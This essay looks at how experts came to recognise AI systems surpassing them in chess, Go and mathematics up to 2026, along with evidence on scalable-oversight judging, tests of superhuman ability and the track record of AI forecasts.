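The evidence for this is mixed. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used small AI models instead of people as judges. They paired stronger models and kept 620 expert-level questions on which the two disagreed and exactly one was right. They then compared debate with a collaborative method, in which the two models look for the source of their disagreement and may change their answers.

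| What the judge had | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No help | 19.6% |
| A debate | 49.2% |
| Independent arguments from both models | 57.0% |
| A collaborative discussion | 62.1% |

Judges did much better with any kind of help than with none. But exactly one of the two models was right on each question, so a judge who tossed a coin to choose between their answers would have scored 50%, slightly more than the judges scored after a debate. Always choosing the answer of the better model in each pair would have scored 64.6%, more than the judges scored with any of the methods.

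The judge also adds little in the collaborative method. The two models ended in agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607, whether it was right or wrong. So the score mostly measures how often the stronger models persuade each other of the right answer. If two systems more capable than any expert had the same blind spot, a judge like this would miss it.

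The models in this experiment are old, and a human expert would be a much better judge than the small models were. Jiang and colleagues found that ordinary debate worked slightly better than collaboration when the judge was stronger. But researchers can measure a method's accuracy only on questions with known answers. If they use it to judge a system that has surpassed the experts, they have to assume that the method still works on questions nobody can check.

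### Questions written by machines

*What AI scores (while we can still keep score)* reports a proposal to treat an AI system as a superintelligence if it can write a test for human experts that they can't answer, even with search engines and other AI systems. The system must have the answers, and the experts must be able to understand and verify them easily once they see them.

Unfortunately, a very simple program can meet all three conditions. A *hash function* turns any text into a short code from which nobody can practically recover the text. The program picks a random text, publishes its code and asks for the text. Nobody else can work out the answer, but anyone can check it in a second. A commenter on the post made the same objection about mathematics, where an examiner can start from a solution and build a problem that is very hard to solve but whose answer is easy to check.

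Another commenter suggested requiring a second AI system to solve the questions without seeing the answers. This rules out the hash trick, since the second system couldn't reverse the hash either. But it also shifts the test to the second system, which would now provide most of the evidence of superhuman ability.

The post suggests that the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture already meets this standard. The counterexample was hard to find and easy to check, but mathematicians had posed the question 87 years earlier, so it is better described as an open problem than as a question written by a machine.

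The post also estimates AI's "math IQ" at 177 or higher, on the basis that only about one American in 8 million gets a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This number means very little, because each country can send only six contestants, and perfect scores would be rare even if hundreds of Americans were capable of them. The scale also depends on how many people can match a system, so it can't measure a system that has surpassed everyone.

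Machine-written questions would be most useful in fields where answers are easy to check, but those fields already have other good tests. A medical system could write the question "Which of these patients will have a visible tumour in two years?", but checking the answer would take two years.

### What can the experts learn from it?

If a system knows things that experts don't, the experts may be able to learn some of them. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023; later published in *PNAS*) tested this with AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that became superhuman at chess by playing against itself.

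They first looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal calculations that went with particular plans. They kept those that contained something absent from human games and helped another AI program choose better moves. For each pattern, or *concept*, they made puzzles from positions where it mattered.

Four grandmasters took part, three of them rated between 2700 and 2800. Each solved four puzzles on each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

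| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 46%. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the same square. The advanced pawn weakened Black's king enough to make a later queen sacrifice work. The grandmaster had missed AlphaZero's plan in all four of the earlier puzzles on that concept, but found it in two of the four new ones.

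The result is encouraging, but it rests on 11 extra correct answers from four people. The study had no comparison group, so easier puzzles or practice could explain some of the gain. The larger problem is that Schut and colleagues marked the answers against AlphaZero's own choices. In chess, AlphaZero's results against other strong programs show that its moves are good. In a field without such results, the study would show only that experts had learned to imitate the system, as a student of astrology can learn to predict what an astrologer will say.

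Better evidence comes from experts who adopt a machine's ideas and then improve their results. Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon, an IBM program from the early 1990s, taught itself backgammon and played some opening rolls differently from experts. After a roll of 4 and 1, for example, many experts left a single piece exposed on a valuable point and hoped to secure it next turn. TD-Gammon moved one of its rearmost pieces instead. Players tested both moves by playing out the positions many times, and the best players adopted the program's choice.

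But TD-Gammon was only about as strong as the best players then. In a 40-game series it finished one point behind Bill Robertie, a former world champion. It judged a few positions better than the experts did, but it wasn't better at the game as a whole.

In Go, the change in human play was broader. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) compared 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021 with the choices of a superhuman Go program. The professionals' decisions improved markedly after superhuman programs appeared. They also played more moves that nobody had played before, and these became associated with better decisions. This evidence again relies on a program's evaluations, but the program's strength against people is not in doubt.

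Having a system teach the experts can show that it knows more than they do, if something other than the system measures their improvement. This test can't detect knowledge that the experts are unable to learn, so their failure to improve is very weak evidence that the system had nothing to teach them.

### Research judgement

Deciding which research is worth doing raises all of these problems. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models agree with experienced researchers about which of two AI safety proposals is better. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals, all written by Claude Opus 4.6. Each proposal went to four of them, who scored it, discussed it in pairs and then revised their scores.

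Before the discussions, researchers agreed with each other's preferences only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs where one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Even on these pairs, they estimate that other researchers match the labels only 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model, matched 60% of the labels.

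Carelessness explains only some of the disagreements. In 23% of cases the researchers had different expectations, for instance about how well a technique would work, and in 21% they gave different weight to qualities such as importance and novelty. In 17% one of them had misread the proposal. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, too little to form a considered opinion. The published schedule allowed 90 minutes of reading and 60 of discussion for 15 proposals, which is ten minutes each.

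Fable 5 is clearly behind the researchers, rather than losing points for being better than them, if we assume that each pair has a right answer, all the researchers are equally accurate, and their mistakes are unrelated. To agree 77% of the time, the researchers would then have to be right about 87% of the time. A perfect judge would score 87%, and a model that scored 60% could be right at most 73% of the time.

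The assumptions could fail, because researchers in the same small field probably share some mistaken opinions. Their agreement would then overstate their accuracy, and a model could lose points for being right. A consistency check gives some evidence that doesn't depend on the researchers' opinions. When Baig and colleagues swapped the order of the two proposals, models changed the probability they gave to a preference by up to 25 percentage points. The order doesn't affect which proposal is better, so at least some of the low scores reflect poor judgement rather than better taste than the researchers'.

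Baig and colleagues also report that Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. The most likely explanation is that progress on those tests hasn't carried over to this task. But a system would also score low if its judgement had surpassed the researchers', and the labels alone can't rule this out.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) instead judges AI proposals against what researchers went on to do. It gave six models the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with papers that people published in 2026. This method gives no credit to a brilliant idea that nobody else had. To check whether it was missing such ideas, the study had experts review proposals without knowing which came from AI, and the ideas that no human paper shared did worst. Those ideas probably were worse, but the experts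 were judging how likely they were to succeed, so they could also have underrated an idea that only a better researcher would appreciate.

The way to test a research proposal is to carry out the research. *TASTE* modelled its proposals on human ones for four-month projects, each with one or two researchers and up to $15,000 of computing per month. At that rate, testing the benchmark's 50 proposals would take roughly 17 to 33 years of researchers' time and up to $3 million of computing. Even then, some projects might not prove important until years later.

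## How long do experts take to recognise it, and why?

The *recognition lag* is the time between when a system first surpasses the experts and when experts generally accept that it has. It was about five years in chess and a little over a year in Go. In mathematics it was probably a few months, at least for proving theorems. These figures are approximate because neither the start nor the end of the lag has a clear date.

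The start of the delay is uncertain because nobody holds a contest at the moment a system overtakes the best experts. Chess matches suggest that programs became as strong as the best players around 2001, but any date from 1999 to 2003 fits the results. In mathematics, developers have systems that outsiders can't test, so the delay could start before any public evidence appears.

The end of the lag is uncertain because acceptance spreads gradually and nobody measures it. Suppose half of specialists accept the conclusion within six months and nine tenths within two years. The lag is then six months or two years, depending on what share counts as general acceptance. News reports can also give opposite impressions of the same evidence. On 12 June 2026, Castelvecchi reported in Nature that humans had outperformed AI in First Proof's second batch. Two days later, Johnson (2026) described the same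 test in the Washington Post article *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* as a guide for a field "grappling with existential questions about its future".

### Chess and Go

In January 1988 a reporter asked Garry Kasparov whether a computer would beat a grandmaster before 2000. "No way," he said. Deep Thought, the predecessor of Deep Blue, beat the Danish grandmaster Bent Larsen that November.

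An expert who is sure that machines can't do something will look for another explanation when one seems to do it. In the second game of their 1997 match, Deep Blue passed up a chance to win pawns and instead shut off Kasparov's counterplay. Kasparov thought a computer would have taken the pawns, so he suspected that a strong player had intervened. IBM made that explanation easier to believe by not handing over the machine's logs during the match.

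Kasparov reassessed his match against Deep Blue almost twenty years later, after analysing the games with modern engines. He came to respect IBM's team more, but thought less of both Deep Blue's play and his own. He no longer considered the machine very strong, even though some of its moves had seemed too good for a computer at the time.

By the end of 2006, when Deep Fritz beat Vladimir Kramnik, few people still doubted that chess programs were better than the best human players. Monty Newborn, a computer scientist who had helped organise the Deep Blue matches, told the New York Times that "the science is done".

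Some of that five-year lag was unavoidable. Programs gained about 38 rating points a year, so one that matched the best players in 2001 would have led by only about 100 points in late 2003. The margin of error in a six-game match is roughly 200 points, so even an open-minded grandmaster could not have known in 2003 that programs were ahead.

Go programs improved much faster. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0, and Google DeepMind published the games the following January. Many professionals who studied them thought the program was well below Lee Sedol's level, and Lee himself expected to win 5–0 or 4–1. But Hajin Lee, a professional player and the secretary-general of the International Go Federation, gave the two sides equal chances. The doubters may well have been right about the October program, but AlphaGo had five more months to improve before it played Lee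 Sedol in March.

In the second game of that match, AlphaGo's 37th move put a stone on the fifth line from the edge, which professionals would normally consider too high. Michael Redmond, a professional commenting in English, called it a very strange move, and his co-commentator thought it was a mistake. Lee took more than ten minutes to reply. AlphaGo estimated that a human would play the move about one time in 10,000. Professionals came to admire it once they saw how well the stone worked with the rest of AlphaGo's position.

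After losing the match 4–1, Lee said he did not necessarily think AlphaGo was superior to him. Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, changed his mind several times. After the first game, Ke wrote that AlphaGo might beat Lee but couldn't beat Ke himself. After three games he thought he would probably lose, but Lee's win in the fourth restored his confidence. He lost it around the new year, when an improved AlphaGo won 60 online games in a row against professionals, including him. He wrote that perhaps no human had even touched the edge of the truth of Go. After losing to AlphaGo again in May 2017, he compared it to a god.

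### Mathematics in 2026

In February 2026 the mathematicians behind First Proof were sceptical of AI. In the Harvard Gazette's *When you do the math, humans still rule* (2026), Lauren Williams said that AI was, "at least at the moment", not so good at making creative leaps. Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist, called the idea of AI replacing mathematicians "complete nonsense". He said this might change, but found it hard to believe that current types of model would suddenly produce genuinely new insights.

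OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture three months later. Quanta Magazine (2026) calls the proof innovative and the first historically significant one from an AI model.

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, commented often enough for readers to follow how his view changed. In July 2025, he wrote that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was obviously not clearly on the horizon (quoted in Willison, 2025). The proof arrived sixteen months later. In February 2026, he thought models were not yet as original as the very best mathematicians but doubted that any part of research was intrinsically beyond them (quoted in Marginal Revolution, *Daniel Litt on AI and Math*, 2026). In May he helped OpenAI check the unit distance result, which he called the only interesting result that AI had so far produced autonomously (according to The Intrinsic Perspective, *Dumbo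 Could Already Fly*).

By July he considered models obviously superhuman at some mathematical tasks. This concession matters only if those tasks include proving difficult theorems, since a pocket calculator is already superhuman at arithmetic.

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, changed his mind just as much. In September 2025 he wrote that AI almost certainly couldn't write a whole research paper properly (also quoted in Willison, 2025). Eleven months later, in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, he wrote that 2026 was "pretty clearly the last year" of mathematics and theoretical computer science research as people had known it.

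Others were slower to recognise it. In August, The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* found reactions ranging from shrugs to an existential crisis. On 10 September, two days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Baker (2026) wrote in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* that some of his colleagues had been in denial and insisted that AI was overhyped. A day later, the 25 Fields medallists accepted in their declaration that language models could solve major problems.

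OpenAI's October release convinced many more people. Alex Kontorovich, chair of mathematics at Rutgers University, said of one proof that "if a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal", according to The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026). Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected short responses from mathematicians. Tim Santens had thought of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis as "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer called the solutions to two problems deeply creative. He considered the problems as far apart as they could be, but found his favourite trick in both solutions. The trick replaces one kind of geometric space with a less obvious object.

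These volunteers aren't a random sample, so they can't show what share of the profession agrees. By November, though, much of the argument about the Riemann hypothesis was over whether an incomprehensible proof counts as a proof. Few people disputed that Claude had helped establish something no mathematician had been able to establish.

| | Chess | Go | Proving open conjectures |
|---|---|---|---|
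| A confident expectation | Kasparov, 1988: no computer will beat a grandmaster before 2000 | Lee Sedol, February 2016: he will win 5–0 or 4–1 | Hairer, February 2026: current types of model are unlikely to produce new insights |
| Machines moved ahead | About 2001 | October 2015 to March 2016 | May to September 2026, perhaps earlier in private |
| Evidence that persuaded most doubters | Matches of 2004–06 | 60 straight wins, winter 2016–17 | Hundreds of results, October 2026 |
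| Experts conceded | About the end of 2006 | January to May 2017 | September to October 2026 |
| Recognition lag | About 5 years | 10 to 19 months | At most about 5 months on the public evidence |

Three cases are too few to establish a trend, but the lag may have become shorter because experts received more evidence in less time. Chess experts had to judge from matches of six or eight games while the machines improved slowly. Go professionals saw 60 games in about a week, and mathematicians received hundreds of results on one day.

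### When recognition comes too early

Experts can also predict a machine's superiority too early. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took about forty.

The best-known example in mathematics is from October 2025, when Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, wrongly claimed that GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (Nusca, 2025) describes what followed. Thomas Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had only found existing papers, and "open" on his website meant only that he didn't know of a paper with a solution. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing. Weil's post disappeared, and OpenAI staff who had repeated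 the claim apologised.

The phrase "found solutions" can mean either solving problems or locating solutions that others have already published. The Decoder notes that Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, used the phrase even though he knew what GPT-5 had contributed. Over the following months, AI tools helped to settle about 100 Erdős problems on the site, mostly by finding forgotten papers.

Bloom could refute the claim within days because he only had to point to the papers. Someone who wrongly says that no AI system can produce a new insight is harder to correct, because the best counterexample may be a system that nobody outside the company that built it can use. So in mathematics, experts tend to refute premature claims quickly, but excessive doubt can last for months.

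False alarms also make later doubts more reasonable. In May 2026, Litt said the unit distance result was the only interesting one AI had found autonomously. If he was right, a mathematician who had dismissed every earlier announcement of such a result would have been right every time. A mathematician who kept dismissing them for the rest of the year would have been badly wrong.

### Why did experts take so long?

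**Experts used weaker models.** Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, an opinion piece by the mathematician Emily Riehl, notes that five commercial models produced no completely correct solutions to the 2025 Olympiad problems. Unreleased models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six. Riehl wrote that she was "still not worried", partly because the chatbots she had tried gave subtly wrong answers to questions at the edge of her field.

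The gap was still there in First Proof's February trial. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that the best public models solved two of the ten problems, and that outsiders who built harnesses around such models solved one more. Systems from OpenAI and Google together solved up to eight, at least partly. Better models, better harnesses or undisclosed human help could each explain some of the difference, although Google said nobody had intervened in its run.

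Xiaolei Wu, one of the mathematicians who responded to the October release, had often asked ChatGPT about a famous problem on the list, which concerns an infinite collection of symmetries called Thompson's group F. He got nowhere and guessed, probably correctly, that he lacked the newest model or enough computing power. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that almost all of the results came from a single agent and a single prompt, so Wu probably wasn't missing a clever prompt. He had expected such results to come about a year later than they did.

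This explanation also fits Go, where professionals had studied an old version of AlphaGo. It fits chess less well, because Kramnik had a copy of Deep Fritz before he played against it.

**Developers kept stronger systems and their results private.** OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that the May result came from an unreleased model. On 1 August, OpenAI published the ten further advances, which came from an internal version of Astra. It released GPT-6 Astra to the public in early September, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), so specialists waited about five weeks before they could try the model themselves.

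First Proof's rules had a similar effect in June. Participating models had to be publicly available, which excluded Google's mathematical system Aletheia and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The rule made sense for a test of what mathematicians could use, but it made the result a poor guide to the best that AI could do. Kevin Barreto, the Cambridge undergraduate, told Castelvecchi that he would have liked to see the companies' internal models tested, to find out where the frontier was.

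Secrecy about results is a separate problem from lack of access to a model. A company could shorten the lag by letting specialists test a private model, even if it published nothing, or by publishing every success and failure, even if it kept the model to itself. Henry Wilton, another respondent in October, complained that OpenAI had not explained how it chose the problems or how often its attempts failed.

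**Checking took time.** Litt said that AI systems in the February trial had produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage" along with the correct proofs. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, found the errors hard to spot because no person who knew what all the words meant would have made them. Wilton expected checking and digesting the October papers to take months.

But slow checking can't be the main cause in general. Chess results need no checking, yet chess had the longest lag of the three. In mathematics, proof assistants now confirm some results within a day. Checking delays recognition mainly when a result has no complete formal proof, as with more than half of the October results.

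After Deep Blue's victory, the standard changed, and many people turned to Go as a better test of intelligence. The astrophysicist Piet Hut, a Go enthusiast, told the New York Times in 1997 that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go, but it took nineteen. The standard has also changed in mathematics, where attention has moved from solving problems to choosing them and understanding the answers.

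Some experts stated their new standard before machines met the old one, so it would be unfair to accuse them of moving the goalposts. In February, when public models were failing most of First Proof's problems, Williams and her colleagues already distinguished between finding a good question, developing a framework for it and solving it, and deliberately tested only the last step. Tao stated his standard only days before OpenAI announced its proof on 8 September. eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* (2026) reproduces his post of 3 September, which used the Navier–Stokes problem to explain how a company could technically solve a problem while adding almost nothing to mathematics.

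Publication dates can be misleading. *Slow Maths* (Gallagher, 2026), an essay by the head of the French Mathematical Society, argues that the process of doing mathematics matters, rather than the final result. It appeared on 3 November, so it looks like a response to the October release, but the editors had received it on 29 September.

Other changes of standard are less convincing. Wu said the problems solved in group theory were almost all the major open ones in his field, yet he saw people claiming that the problems solved in their own fields were not so important after all. For Navier–Stokes, the Clay Institute had written down its standard in 2000, but that didn't end the argument. Scientific American wrote that the problem as written was solved, but that some experts might say OpenAI had used a loophole, because the proof depends on an external force.

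A mathematician who says that AI proves theorems better than people but understands them worse has recognised that AI has surpassed people at proving. The new standard, understanding, delays recognition only when someone uses it to deny that AI is better at proving.

People's interests can affect how readily they accept that an AI system has surpassed the best experts. Mathematicians have reasons to resist that conclusion. The forum post *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* describes academics who fear for their jobs and to whom their life's work suddenly seems not to matter. AI companies, however, gain publicity and investment from announcing breakthroughs, as they did in October 2025. Commercial interest can also delay recognition. IBM had little to gain from a rematch after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, and dismantling the machine left the question of whether it was the better player open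 for years.

An expert's personal stake in a problem doesn't predict very well whether they will concede that an AI has solved it. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist, had been working towards a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture since about 2009 when OpenAI released its model's proof on 6 October. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reports that their nine-year-old son taunted her that a robot had solved the problem she had worked on for her whole career. Few people had a stronger motive to doubt the proof, but she started reading it that night.

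The movement of mathematicians into AI companies may matter more in the long run. Quanta Magazine reported in April that some were leaving universities for OpenAI, Google and mathematical start-ups. These mathematicians are the best placed to know what unreleased systems can do, but they also have the strongest commercial reasons to be enthusiastic and are probably not free to discuss the details.

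The difference between public and private systems seems the most important of these causes in mathematics. It explains why able people who tested models carefully still reached outdated conclusions. In chess, the machines' slowly growing lead and the small number of games explain more of the delay.

### Were the sceptics right about the systems they had seen?

Sceptics can reply, often correctly, that they accurately described the systems available to them. Public models solved only two of First Proof's February problems, and the chatbots Riehl tried made mistakes about her subject. Even the headline "humans still rule" was probably right in February, since there is no public evidence that any system had surpassed the best mathematicians at research by then. Litt's remark about the Riemann hypothesis also holds up, because in July 2025 nobody could clearly see such a proof coming. He had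 added that some of the obstacles might be solved soon.

The reply doesn't apply to predictions. Hairer may have described the models of the time accurately, but he also doubted that models of that type would soon produce new insights, and one of OpenAI's models produced one in May. When successors arrive every few months, a system's failures are weak evidence of what the next one will do. Lee Sedol made much the same mistake when he judged the March version of AlphaGo by the games an earlier version had played in October.

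Some headlines about "AI" rest on tests of public models alone, so they can overlook more capable unreleased ones. When Nature reported in June that humans outperformed AI, an unreleased model had already answered a question that specialists had failed to answer for 80 years. A narrower statement, that four named public systems had each failed at least three of ten problems, would have stayed true no matter how quickly AI improved.

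### Three lags in one result

The recognition lag has three parts: the time from when a system can first do something to when its developer publishes the result, from publication to verification, and from verification to acceptance. The public dates for the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture are enough to estimate each part roughly.

The conjecture, proposed by Subhash Khot in 2002, concerns equations such as x − y = 3, where only remainders after division by a fixed prime number p count. If all the equations can be true at once, they are easy to solve: you pick a value for one variable, use it to work out the variables that share an equation with it, and continue. If even a few equations have to be false, this method breaks down, because a single false equation gives a wrong value that spreads to other variables. The conjecture is that for large enough p, finding an assignment that satisfies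 1% of the equations is *NP-hard*, even when some assignment satisfies 99% of them. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

| Part of the lag | Dates in 2026 | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Capability to publication | 23 September or earlier, to 6 October | At least 13 days |
| Publication to verification | 6 October, to 30 October at the latest | 0 to 24 days |
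| Verification to acceptance | October to early November | None for some specialists, perhaps weeks for others |

OpenAI dated its paper 23 September and released it on 6 October, thirteen days later. The full delay was longer, because the model must have found the argument before the paper was ready, and it may have been able to find it weeks before anyone asked.

The estimate of how long verification took depends on what counts as verification. The paper came with a Lean proof, so a computer had checked the logic by the day of publication. But Leech and colleagues pointed out on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed whether the formal statements in the release matched the original problems. Specialists also had to work through the paper itself, which Moshkovitz found impossible to read without AI help. She had to ask GPT-6 Astra to assemble one of the central claims from pieces scattered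 through the text.

Planet Musings (2026) reports that by 30 October she had studied the proof closely with Khot, Johan Håstad, Dor Minzer and others, and given two talks on it. She could explain its main innovation as a new error-correcting code, a way of adding redundancy to data so that errors can be detected. The announcement of her next talk, on 4 November, still had the title "The Unique Games Conjecture – Proved (!!?)".

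The people closest to the problem accepted the achievement before they understood it, so for them the third part of the lag was zero or even negative. On 7 October Aaronson was already "pretty sure that it's a proof", and Moshkovitz was talking about how much there was to learn from "the aliens". Specialists in other fields had less reason to hurry, and nobody has measured how long they took.

The first two parts of the lag can also happen in the opposite order. OpenAI asked outside mathematicians to verify the unit distance result before announcing it in May, which delayed publication but left little to check afterwards. In October 2025 Weil made his announcement first, and Bloom then checked it publicly.

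Better proof assistants will keep shortening the second part, but not the first, which depends on when a company decides to publish. Outsiders can't measure the first part properly because only the developer knows when its system became able to do the work.

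## What does the record imply for forecasts?

Forecasters have usually expected AI systems to match the best experts later than the systems actually did. Their errors were mostly modest when they projected a known test score one year ahead, but very large when they guessed the date of a distant milestone, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

### How the forecasts turned out

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts on the risks in question, and others were *superforecasters*, people with an unusually accurate record in earlier forecasting contests. One question was what year AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI did so in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had put the chance of this happening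 by then at 2.3%, and the experts had put it at 8.6%.

Events with a 2.3% chance sometimes happen, so this result proves little by itself. But both groups also underestimated the scores that language models would reach on three written tests. Across all four questions, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. The same advances in language models drove all four results, so they are closer to one large surprise than four separate ones.

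The participants overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024, so they weren't pessimistic about every technology. The median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

Forecasts from a survey about 2025 were much more accurate. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) reports that 421 people responded between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Epoch AI later compared their median forecasts with the results.

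| Test | Best score respondents were shown | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning, human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The final median forecast for FrontierMath, 40%, was almost exactly right, in large part because some people answered after OpenAI announced its model o3, which scored 24%. The median forecast from people who answered before the announcement was already too low by the end of 2024, with a full year still to go.

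In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published a study of the biological risks from language models, based on forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled forecasters. They estimated when a model would match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most of the experts expected this to happen after 2030, but o3 had already done it, so they were wrong about what existing models could do.

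Forecasts for the Riemann hypothesis were further off than any of these. Around November 2025, the median forecast of 21 users on the prediction site Metaculus was December 2059. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Metaculus forecasts were in the 2040s in July 2026 and at about 2035 just before the announcement. He adds that many users rarely update their forecasts, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier, but still well after 2026. When somebody asked Claude about a 40-day window, it gave a probability of 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated.

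The October results didn't prepare people for the announced AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis either. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) calls the announcement a huge surprise, even after everything else that had happened in 2026. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that a dinner guest asked him the night before whether an AI proof was still several years away, and he replied that nobody should be sure of such things any more.

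### Why were some errors so much larger?

To predict when AI will reach a milestone, a forecaster has to know how fast systems are improving and how far they still have to go. People could roughly estimate both for FrontierMath. For the Riemann hypothesis, they knew only that mathematicians had been unable to settle it since 1859, which is weak evidence of how hard it is for a machine. If systems gain 10 points a year on some scale and a milestone is between 5 and 200 points away, it could arrive anywhere from six months to 20 years from now.

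A failed attempt doesn't show how far an AI system is from succeeding. In an attempt that Anthropic reported in August 2026, Claude quickly gave up on the Riemann hypothesis. Three months later, an internal version of Claude, working with Alpöge, had proved it.

A short horizon doesn't make a forecast reliable when there is no trend to extend. In 2021 the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest to forecast scores on the MATH test, which had come out only months earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the actual scores fell far into the upper tail of the forecasts. Knowing the field also seems to help. The superforecasters in that contest missed by the widest margin and underestimated progress again the following year, when machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved.

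Trends also break. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how the best models' scores on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, rose only from 0% in 2020 to 5% in 2024, which led many people to expect years of slow progress. That December, o3 scored over 75%.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys experts and superforecasters, had a similar surprise in 2026. Between 20 April and 11 May, it asked about *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that it can complete 80% of the time. The best model's time horizon was then 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that a measurement on 8 May, less than three weeks after the survey opened, put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos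 model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was already most of the increase the median expert had expected by the end of the year.

An outdated starting point caused part of the error on Cybench. AI Digest had told respondents that the best score was 35%, unaware that the US AI Safety Institute had measured 45% for o1. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points. Adding the same gain to 45% would have given a forecast of 72% and halved the error. The virology experts' mistake was an extreme case, since they predicted that something would happen in the future when it already had. When people are slow to recognize what AI can already do, their forecasts also get worse, because they extrapolate from systems they wrongly believe to be the best.

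A long run of forecast revisions in the same direction also suggests that forecasters are reacting too little to each new result, though a single revision is normal. A forecaster who expects to assign a higher probability next month should assign it now. Over twelve months, the Riemann forecasts moved more than twenty years earlier. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, moved one researcher's date for a fully automated programmer from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, according to its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

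Forecasters can also overreact. In the week after the Riemann proof, a real-money market's probability that somebody would settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%. (P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve.) Mowshowitz thinks the jump was too large, although he also thinks 5% was too low.

### Does progress slow down at human level?

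A forecaster might expect AI to reach expert level and then stall. One LEAP panellist, quoted in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), suggested that training a model to surpass human experts in mathematics might be a different kind of problem from training it to match them. A model can learn to match people by imitating them, but to surpass them it needs problems that nobody has solved for it and a way to tell when it has solved one.

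The record so far shows no stall. The table treats a chess rating of about 2000 as strong amateur level and uses the steady growth in chess programs' ratings to estimate when they reached it. For Go, it uses 2012, when the program Zen, given a four-stone head start, beat the professional Masaki Takemiya.

| Field | Strong amateur | Clearly superhuman | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | About 1979 | 2004–06 | About 26 years |
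| Go | About 2012 | Winter 2016–17 | About 5 years |
| Proving theorems | July 2025 (Olympiad gold) | November 2026 (Riemann hypothesis) | 16 months |

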